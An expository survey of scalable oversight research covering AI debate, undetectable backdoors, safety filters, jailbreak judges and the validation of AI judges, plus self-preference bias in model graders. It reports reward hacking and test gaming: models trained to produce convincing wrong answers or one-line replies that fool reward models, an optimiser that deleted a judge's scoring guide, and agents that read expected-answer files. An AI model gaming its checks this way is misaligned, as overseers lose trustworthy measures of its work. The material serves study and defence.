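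Nobody can write down an exact test for whether a long contract protects the client. A lawyer could read every clause, but that would be far too expensive if a developer needed thousands of contracts marked to train a model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why classical interactive proofs don't help. These proofs need the whole calculation in mathematical form, but a lawyer's opinion of a clause isn't available in that form, so the verifier can only ask for it.

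In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover to get around this. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each tries to find the weak point in the other's case, and the argument narrows until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. A critic says that one function gives the wrong result on a certain input. The code's author traces the function through and says that it doesn't. The critic objects to one step, which relies on a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

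Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who checks only small steps can settle the same class of questions that Shamir's theorem covers. Their result still holds if some of the steps call for human judgement. But it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two systems of equal ability, proper incentives to argue, and one side that tells the truth. The 2018 proposal acknowledged that it relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

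### Flaws that neither side can find

Lying is sometimes easier in debates of this kind. In 2020 Beth Barnes described an example that had turned up when people tried them out, which researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. If two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, are multiplied together, a fast test will show that the product isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from the fast test that one of these ten statements is false, but he doesn't know which. He picks one, she splits it into ten again, and so on until the judge checks a single candidate and finds that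 it is not a factor.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. The judge would have seen much the same debate if the number really had been prime, so this kind of record is no evidence for her claim. The Academic sceptics would have recognised the problem, though their version involved a god and this one requires only ordinary computers.

One way to avoid this problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements on any question very accurately. Writing out the full argument also takes much of the work that debate was meant to save.

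Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer to have Bob give each of Alice's statements a probability instead of finding the false one. In the prime example, he can say that each part has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and that one part certainly contains a factor. Alice then has to pick a statement and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and she earns a reward in proportion to his error. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, she will probably pick a part without one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part again, he will be off by about 1 percentage point. She earns very little, and Bob can keep saying that her number isn't prime.

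The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her statements make little difference to her conclusion. Without a stable argument, she loses even if she is right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and its last three listed authors found and fixed the mistake.

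### How delicate can an argument be?

Li and colleagues improve on this result with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either picks one to challenge or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some question are sound and support her view, and she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking one of those. But if she says that exactly 50 papers support her, being wrong about a single one would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only 2 per cent. Bob may have this sort of argument thrown out.

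The saving is large when the arguments are nested. Say that each paper's soundness rests in the same way on 99 further claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and a person can judge the claims at the bottom. There are 970,299 of these. If Alice lies at the top, and has a two-thirds majority to defend at every level, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least

¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64.

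Running the debate 300 times would catch her more than 99 per cent of the time, and the human would judge 300 claims instead of nearly a million.

This guarantee is worst-case because it holds for each individual question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Each debater's best strategy is also to be honest, whatever the other does.

The restriction to robust arguments is serious, because a chain of reasoning fails if any step fails. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps is as sensitive as an argument can be, and so is the claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can avoid this restriction if the procedure can only query human judgement as a black box. If even the best way of splitting a claim is sensitive, someone has to make correspondingly many queries.

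Chen and colleagues arrived at a similar condition after removing the second debater. They showed that a single prover is enough if the final answer would stay the same after a small share of the human judgements changed. The basic idea is to spot-check the judgements. If an answer can be wrong only when at least 1 per cent of the judgements behind it are wrong, 460 random checks will find a wrong judgement about 99 per cent of the time, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. They think this robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an answer that depends on nobody having made one isn't worth much.

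That is a sensible way to treat evidence from many papers or witnesses, but it is less reassuring when someone needs to know whether a long computer program has even one security hole.

All these theorems also assume that the human judges the final small question correctly. Random mistakes would do limited damage to a robust argument, but work by Voudouris shows that systematic mistakes could let a dishonest debater win (cited in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

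### Debates with real judges

Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to each choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start from a false belief about the general topic.

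Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a modest improvement given that random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised this to 65.3 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The results for AI judges were less encouraging. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9. That drop could be due to chance. When panels of copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that was alone in having the wrong one.

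*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The paper compares this with letting the proposer argue alone. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. False positives matter a lot in training because they reward a model for flawed work.

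In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own after a critique, and summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues admit that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic would help when it knows something the judge doesn't and someone tests its claims.

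None of these debaters had been trained to win debates, so the experiments don't test theorems about the best strategies. Carro and colleagues report two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. Wells found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton found that debate training led to less exploitation of the reward signal than ordinary training with AI feedback.

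It is unclear whether this will keep working as models improve. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels that measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

### Faults that no efficient test will find

Freivalds's checker checks a single answer. A buyer of a trained model wants assurance that it gives no dangerous answer on any input, which can be much harder to check.

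Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a fault in any model and trigger it at will, and that no efficient test will find the fault, whatever inputs the testers try. For some training methods, efficient testers can't tell the model from a clean one even if they examine its complete workings and all its training data. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, similar to the assumption that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers.

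The grader with a planted line went wrong on one sum in 1,000, so an inspector who checked a few thousand sums would have found the fault. No feasible number of tests is enough to find the fault in the corrupted model. It differs from the clean one, and a tester with unlimited time could find the difference, but as Cicero argued, a difference we can't detect can't guide our assent. The adversary here is also far less powerful than Descartes's deceiver. It needs only ordinary computers, because the testers have only ordinary computers too.

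The theorem means that a clean test record can't certify that a model is free of such a fault if the person who trained it might have wanted to plant one. It doesn't imply that any model in use contains one.

It may still be possible to make a planted fault harmless. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on removing such faults without detecting them. For example, suppose a program is supposed to triple numbers but has a hidden fault that makes it get 6,113 wrong. A user can safely find three times 6,113 by picking a large random number *s*, running the program on 6,113 + *s* and then on *s*, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Almost certainly, neither input triggers the fault. This works because tripling has a simple structure that lets us get one answer from two others. It is hard to see how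 to do the same for a model that assesses job applications.

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can fail as well. They consider a filter that blocks prompts that would lead the model to produce something harmful. They show that for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Roughly speaking, the filter lacks the time the model has to work out what the prompt means.

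This result would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then someone would have to make sure the filter was safe, and the company might as well use the filter in place of the model. Ball and colleagues also have a result about filters that read the model's answers, which holds even for filters more powerful than the model. It concerns cases where the harm itself is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

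Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, which is a broad claim to draw from proofs that unsafe models of a certain kind could exist. They acknowledge that the models in their main proof are contrived, but point out that weaknesses in computer security have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for instance, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as an unlikely special case. The results also concern filters that can't see inside the model, so they leave open what examining its workings could reveal.

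These filters have a harder job than the verifier of common divisors, which only has to check the proof supplied with each answer and reject any answer without a valid one. A company could in principle also block any answer from its model that lacked a proof of harmlessness. But for most of what people ask language models, nobody knows how to state exactly what such a proof would have to show, so developers use AI judges instead.

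## What does testing an AI judge establish once a model is optimised against it?

Developers usually validate an AI judge by asking people to label a sample of model outputs as right or wrong, or as harmful or harmless, and counting how often the judge gives the same verdict. Because the labels come from people, this isn't self-certification.

The labels are also the expensive part, and asking the judge how confident it is may be a poor substitute for them. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) found in *VERA* that their judges' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether the verdicts were correct.

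### What agreement with people measures

A high rate of agreement can mean little when one label is rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two language models under an attack meant to make them comply with harmful requests. People counted 48 of the responses as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of these and flagged 45 others. It still agreed with people on 960 responses, or 92 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95 per cent.

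Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which takes away the agreement that would come about by chance, given how often each side flags something:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The best of the eight evaluators reached 0.81. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 responses, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 112. The attack's measured success rate therefore ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator.

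It helps to count missed harmful responses and false alarms separately. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses with human labels. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) A classifier trained for this task found 97 per cent of the harmful responses, though about one in six of its flags was false. Three general-purpose chat models, which were instructed to grade but not trained for it, found 65, 17 and 6 per cent. The weakest agreed with the human labels 57 per cent of the time but found only 16 of roughly 270 harmful responses. These were small open models with untuned instructions, so a more careful developer could probably do better.

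Error rates also vary with the subject. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its evaluator against 600 human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The evaluator missed 11.4 per cent of the successful attempts in cyber security and 33 per cent in biology.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The classifier's precision was 0.835 on 596 responses, about 45 per cent of which were harmful, and it wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless ones. But precision depends on how common harm is. If only 5 per cent of responses were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about three-quarters of its flags would be false. This is a good reason to follow Gao's other advice and measure the judge on a labelled slice of the data it will grade.

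### Three hundred rejections and five hundred tries

Suppose a developer draws 300 wrong answers at random from those a model currently produces, and the judge rejects every one. If the judge really accepted 1 per cent of such answers, the chance of this clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

So the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below about 1 per cent. (After a clean test, the upper limit is always roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.)

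This limit holds for answers drawn in the same way as the 300. To optimise a model against a judge is to adjust the model, or choose among its outputs, so that the judge's scores go up, and the answers that result are no longer a random draw. Suppose the false-positive rate is exactly 1 per cent, and somebody can submit 500 independent wrong answers. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is

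1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The searcher needs no insight into the judge and no unusual computing power, so this adversary is far weaker than Descartes's demon. To keep the searcher's chance of success down to 5 per cent, the judge could accept no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers. To show that the judge met this standard, the developer would have to test it on about 29,000 wrong answers and see it reject them all. The developer therefore needs about 58 more labels for every try that the searcher gets.

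Training can do more damage than random search, because each accepted answer makes similar answers more likely. Suppose the judge accepts every answer of some odd type that makes up one in 10,000 of the model's wrong answers. A random sample of 300 wrong answers has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. If the model produces such an answer during training, that type may become its usual answer. The judge's false-positive rate on the model's new output would then be close to 100 per cent, even though the judge had not changed.

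How much this matters depends on whether the model can also find right answers. If 20 per cent of its answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, about 96 per cent of accepted answers are right. But on a question the model never gets right, every accepted answer is wrong, and more tries only raise the chance that the judge accepts one.

### The same classifier on harder cases

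The classifier that did best in Gao's test was right 90 per cent of the time. It did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four safety judges. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four language models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the responses. On a set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers put harmful requests directly to the models, the classifier correctly judged about 45 per cent of one model's responses and 58 per cent of another's.

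The audit attributes the drop to differences between the validation data and the cases the judge is used on. Attacks distort the text models produce, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

To save money, the researchers asked people to label only the responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. This selection can also greatly change a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, and a judge gets all of those right but guesses on the other 100. It will be right 95 per cent of the time on the whole set, but 50 per cent of the time on those 100.

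So the "coin flip" in the title describes hard cases, and doesn't mean that these judges are useless on ordinary output. But an attacker who keeps trying will submit hard cases. One of the five attacks, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, appeared to be the most successful in one comparison but was the least successful once the researchers allowed for false flags. Running the attacks for longer also didn't consistently produce responses that human labellers rated as more harmful.

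### Rewarding answers that look right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou measured what happens when a model trains on a judge's approval. A small language model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from a public set of school maths problems and judged them itself, without an answer key. Training then made answers like those it had accepted more likely, and answers like those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, checking its answers against a key that neither the model nor the judge had seen.

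| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted (one of three runs) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

Anyone watching only the judge's verdicts would have seen a model go from fairly good to excellent.

Without an answer key, the judge could only score how plausible an answer looked. Such judges work because right answers tend to look plausible, but some wrong answers do too. Zhou had deliberately made the model answer without working through the problem, so it had little room to get more answers right. Training instead raised the scores the judge gave by making wrong answers more convincing to that judge, though not necessarily to anyone else.

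To check that rewarding the judge's approval was what had changed its overestimate, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. This time the overestimate hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. After training on the judge's approval, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. Padding and odd formatting therefore don't explain the judge's mistakes.

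This judge accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers before training began and would have failed any sensible validation, so the experiment doesn't show a reliable judge becoming unreliable. It does show that testing judges before training can be a poor guide to which will be most reliable afterwards. Zhou ran the same experiment with models of three sizes, each judging itself. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the middle-sized model looked much the strictest at first, accepting 44 per cent of wrong answers when the others accepted 60 and 65 per cent. After training, it accepted 93 per cent and the other two each accepted 89 per cent.

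The effect was also much smaller where the model was usually right. A judge can't overestimate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it was right on 84 per cent of a related set of problems, and the overestimate after training was only about 9 percentage points. With a model from another developer, the effect appeared clearly in only three of five runs.

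Even without any training, choosing the answers a judge prefers can widen the gap between its approval and actual success. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and pick the one it judged best. The programs it picked passed their tests 29 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for programs taken at random. But the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

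### Grading every step

A judge that scores only the final answer may be easy to fool, so some developers use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition. The model's only reward was the score from one of two public process reward models, Skywork and Qwen.

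With Skywork as the grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent, or roughly one of the 30 problems. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to reply with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen's developers had trained it to find the first wrong step, and that sentence contains no wrong step.

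The important result is that the judge's scores went up even though accuracy was low. The low accuracy alone isn't surprising, because a model this small could hardly solve competition problems in the first place.

To find out how much of the increase was a matter of style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Skywork had given the untrained model an average of 0.246 and the trained model 0.641. After the rewording, the trained model's average fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

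(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43 per cent

of the gain. The rest may include some better reasoning, though on the training problems it wasn't enough to produce many right answers.

The researchers had already tested both graders for sensitivity to style by rewording ordinary solutions, and both did well. Skywork's scores changed by only about 0.02 on average. That test used a larger version of Skywork than the training did, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But I think we should expect the contrast, because the researchers reworded solutions without regard to the score, while training favoured whatever wording the grader scored higher.

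In a tougher test, the researchers searched directly for extra text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the small Skywork model's scores from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed against Qwen. Passing this test didn't protect Qwen, which ordinary training then defeated within 100 steps.

A good average score can also hide a weakness that training can exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one altered to exploit a known kind of weakness. On average, each model preferred the sound answer in between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of pairs, but each did poorly in at least one category, and one preferred the sound answer only 21 per cent of the time in its worst category. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

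Researchers call it over-optimisation when a model keeps gaining reward after its real performance has begun to fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary of their results, a larger reward model delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) similarly reports that, among AI judges from the same family, models learned to exploit the weaker ones faster.

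### The optimiser that deleted the judge

An optimiser can raise the validation score itself without improving anything. Vansh Wahi, an engineer who ran self-improving AI systems for reviewing contracts and code, describes a case of this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026).

An AI judge rated software projects from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 on average. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept the version that produced ratings closest to the reference. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the program couldn't read, so the program recorded a default rating of 3 for every project. The average error fell to 0.92, and the system adopted this version. A person checking the results discovered the failure.

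For example, if experts rate four projects 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4, the judge's average error is 1.25. Giving every project a 3 reduces the error to 0.5 but removes any information about which project is better.

Wahi's other cases are just as instructive:

- Some AI agents could read files left over from earlier tests, including the expected answers, and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, they scored 68 per cent.
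- An optimiser filled an agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed went from 23 to 80 per cent, and the agent was no better at finding real defects.
- A data error had reversed some of the human labels, so the judge marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes. The optimiser then removed the rules that had produced those warnings.

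In the last case the judge applied its labels faithfully, and the fault was in the outside reference meant to check it. Most of these tests were small, Wahi ran each one once, and nobody else can repeat them because the systems are private. They are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

### Which remedies helped?

Zhou tried several ways of strengthening the judge, testing each on answers from a model that had already trained against the plain version.

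| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 91% |
| The same, with a larger model as judge | 77% |
| Has instructions to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure | 72% |
| Three judges from different developers must all accept | 55% |
| Writes down its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The third and fifth figures come from 128 questions and the others from 1,319, but the differences are far too large for that to explain them. The panel of three did poorly because its members tended to accept the same mistakes. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward in training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

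Making the judge commit to its own answer first works because, if that answer is independent of the one it is grading, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than the rate at which it gets such problems wrong, which was about 7 per cent. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer, it accepted wrong answers at about ten times that rate, so the answer it was grading must have influenced its calculation.

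The figure of 1.2 per cent needs care because the model had learned to fool a judge that worked differently. A fairer test is to train a model against the improved judge, and Zhou did this with the version that never sees the answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the upper limit at about 1 per cent by the same sort of calculation as before. This sample is better than the developer's 300 because it came from a model trained against this judge. But the 380 answers were repeated attempts at the same 128 questions, so they weren't fully independent, and the training lasted only two rounds.

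More fundamentally, the remedy gives little help with tasks that the judge can't already do itself. The judge tested here solved 93 per cent of the problems itself. On the programming problems, where the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first made it slightly worse. For a judge with several times as many parameters, committing first cut the overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which works for whole numbers but not for essays.

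A cheaper way to improve a judge is to show it the evidence it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find claims that their source documents didn't support. When the judges saw only the claims, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 (guessing scores 0.5). When they also saw the documents, it was 0.775 to 0.795. The documents made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

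Kumar and colleagues also measured what happens when a system acts on the advice of a judge that lacks this material. They asked a model to write text that met a list of requirements, then to revise it using criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the list. The share of requirements that the text met fell from 84 to 70 per cent. It rose to 87 per cent when the researchers told the model to revise without any criticism, and to 90 per cent when they gave it an exact list of the failures. More rounds of the badly informed judge's criticism did more harm.

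Wahi revised the wording of a judge's scoring guide over four rounds without improving the judge's performance. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score, without changing the guide, raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. That is five more projects out of 54, from a single run, so some of the gain may be luck. Another model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the projects.

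I find Wahi's other measures more persuasive, because they limit what a mistaken judge can do. In the final system, an AI judge still reviews each proposed change, but it can't approve one that has failed a fixed mechanical check. The system also reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers performance. Over roughly 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The AI judge had approved six of them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. But as Wahi admits, the mechanical checks catch only the faults that somebody thought to list.

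Wahi also recommends planting a few test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score becomes a reason to investigate. The idea came from a case in the contract tests that accidentally required the agent to report a full stop as a serious legal violation. Passing it revealed which agents had read the expected answers.

### When nothing is searching for the judge's mistakes

Much of what people ask of AI judges involves no search at all. A company may want to know roughly what share of last month's answers were unhelpful, and nobody wrote those answers to please the judge. The company can even correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose that on a labelled sample the judge flags 90 per cent of unhelpful answers and 2 per cent of helpful ones, and that it flags 12 per cent of last month's answers. The true share is then about

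(0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 11 per cent.

Here an average-case test is exactly what the company needs, provided the labelled sample resembles the month's work.

Selection by a judge can also help if some of the answers are good and the judge can recognise them. Both conditions held in Kwok and colleagues' work on Terminal-Bench. In Zhou's programming experiment, however, the typical attempt failed and the judge could barely tell good programs from bad.

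Testing a judge before training is still useful. Zhou found that multiplying the judge's initial false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong put different settings in roughly the right order of risk. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites two other studies in which testing a judge or reward model beforehand gave some indication of what happened under selection or training. Such results can't guarantee a judge's reliability, but developers can use them to choose between judges.

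Once training has begun, the best protection is to test the model's latest output with a check that the training doesn't reward it for passing. A large problem can be found with very little marking. After the training in Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, but only about one in five of the accepted answers was right. A person who marked ten accepted answers from each round would have noticed at once. Smaller problems take more marking, and the 3-divided-by-*n* rule gives an idea of how much.

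A check on a judge stays informative only if it is kept out of the optimisation. Wahi's team tuned a judge on 15 projects until it agreed with the human ratings 80 per cent of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed 52 per cent of the time. Similarly, a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the hidden questions has started optimising against those questions, and needs new ones to measure how good that version is.

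## Can an AI system evaluate itself or a model like it?

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often use models to grade answers. A model may grade its own answers, another model from the same family may grade them, or a panel of models from different developers may vote on them. The judges in each successive arrangement are less like the model they grade, which helps only if they make different mistakes from that model.

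### A preference for its own answers

Researchers reported in 2023 that models used as judges tend to rate their own outputs above those of other models, and they have argued about the cause ever since. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own writing also favour it more, while Wataoka thought that judges simply prefer text they find predictable.

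A model might also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them. If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is +2.

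The models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. All eight did so, including those whose answers the others ranked among the worst. The bias remained when the scoring guide was removed, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only about a tenth of a place. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

This measure compares judges with each other, so it doesn't show which one was right. Some of the bias may come from a model's beliefs rather than from favouritism. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it, and will then give a high rank to answers that recommend it. This is still a problem for the patient if the drug is wrong, because the model approves its answer on the basis of the same mistake that produced it.

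To find out whether judges are wrong about their own work, somebody needs the right answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" in a piece of writing, or a test that a piece of code must pass. They looked only at requirements that an output had failed and counted how often the judge said it had met them. Then they calculated

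self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-positive rate on outputs from unrelated models.

A judge that wrongly passes 6 per cent of its own failures and 4 per cent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On the writing tasks, eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. On the coding tasks, most judges clearly favoured themselves. The most accurate judge, GPT-5, was right 97 per cent of the time and had a ratio of about 20.

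A good programmer can show the same combination. She catches most of the mistakes in other people's code, so the denominator of the ratio is small. The mistakes that remain in her own code are mostly ones she can't see, because she would have fixed the others. GPT-5 may have a high ratio for the same reason. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier models. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were better, but on questions they had got wrong, they preferred their own answers more often than weak models did.

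### Bias or uncertainty?

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may pick its own about half the time. If researchers look only at the questions the judge got wrong, all of those picks will look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asking the judge to choose again. The paper counts as bias only how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than the other model's.

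They repeated four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper attributes an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, although its abstract describes that figure differently. The individual results are more informative. Here are six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on general requests, where three other models decided which answer was worse:

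| Parameters | Chance of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models judged at close to chance and treated their own bad answers the same as others'. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes was specific to their own answers, about half for the largest. So although uncertainty explains much of the self-preference in older experiments, it would be risky to assume that it explains as much in today's far more capable judges.

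Chae and colleagues tried to remove writing style from the question. They gave ten models a list of 200 story elements and asked each to pick the 20 that would make the best story. The models then scored the selections out of 7 without knowing which model had made each one. A simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, so the models had recognisable tastes. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But nearly every other judge also liked the selections made by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest gap.

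The researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave more than 80 per cent of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores. The remaining judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. The researchers found no significant preference when they kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. This is good evidence that models don't automatically favour their own choices. It is weaker evidence about medical answers or code, where a judge can share the author's false beliefs.

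In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections scored about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, but Ansari and colleagues' blind rankings show that it isn't enough.

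Even a judge without favouritism may be bad at evaluating its own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, mentions the chemistry system ChemCrow. Its developers reported that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

### Siblings share more than a name

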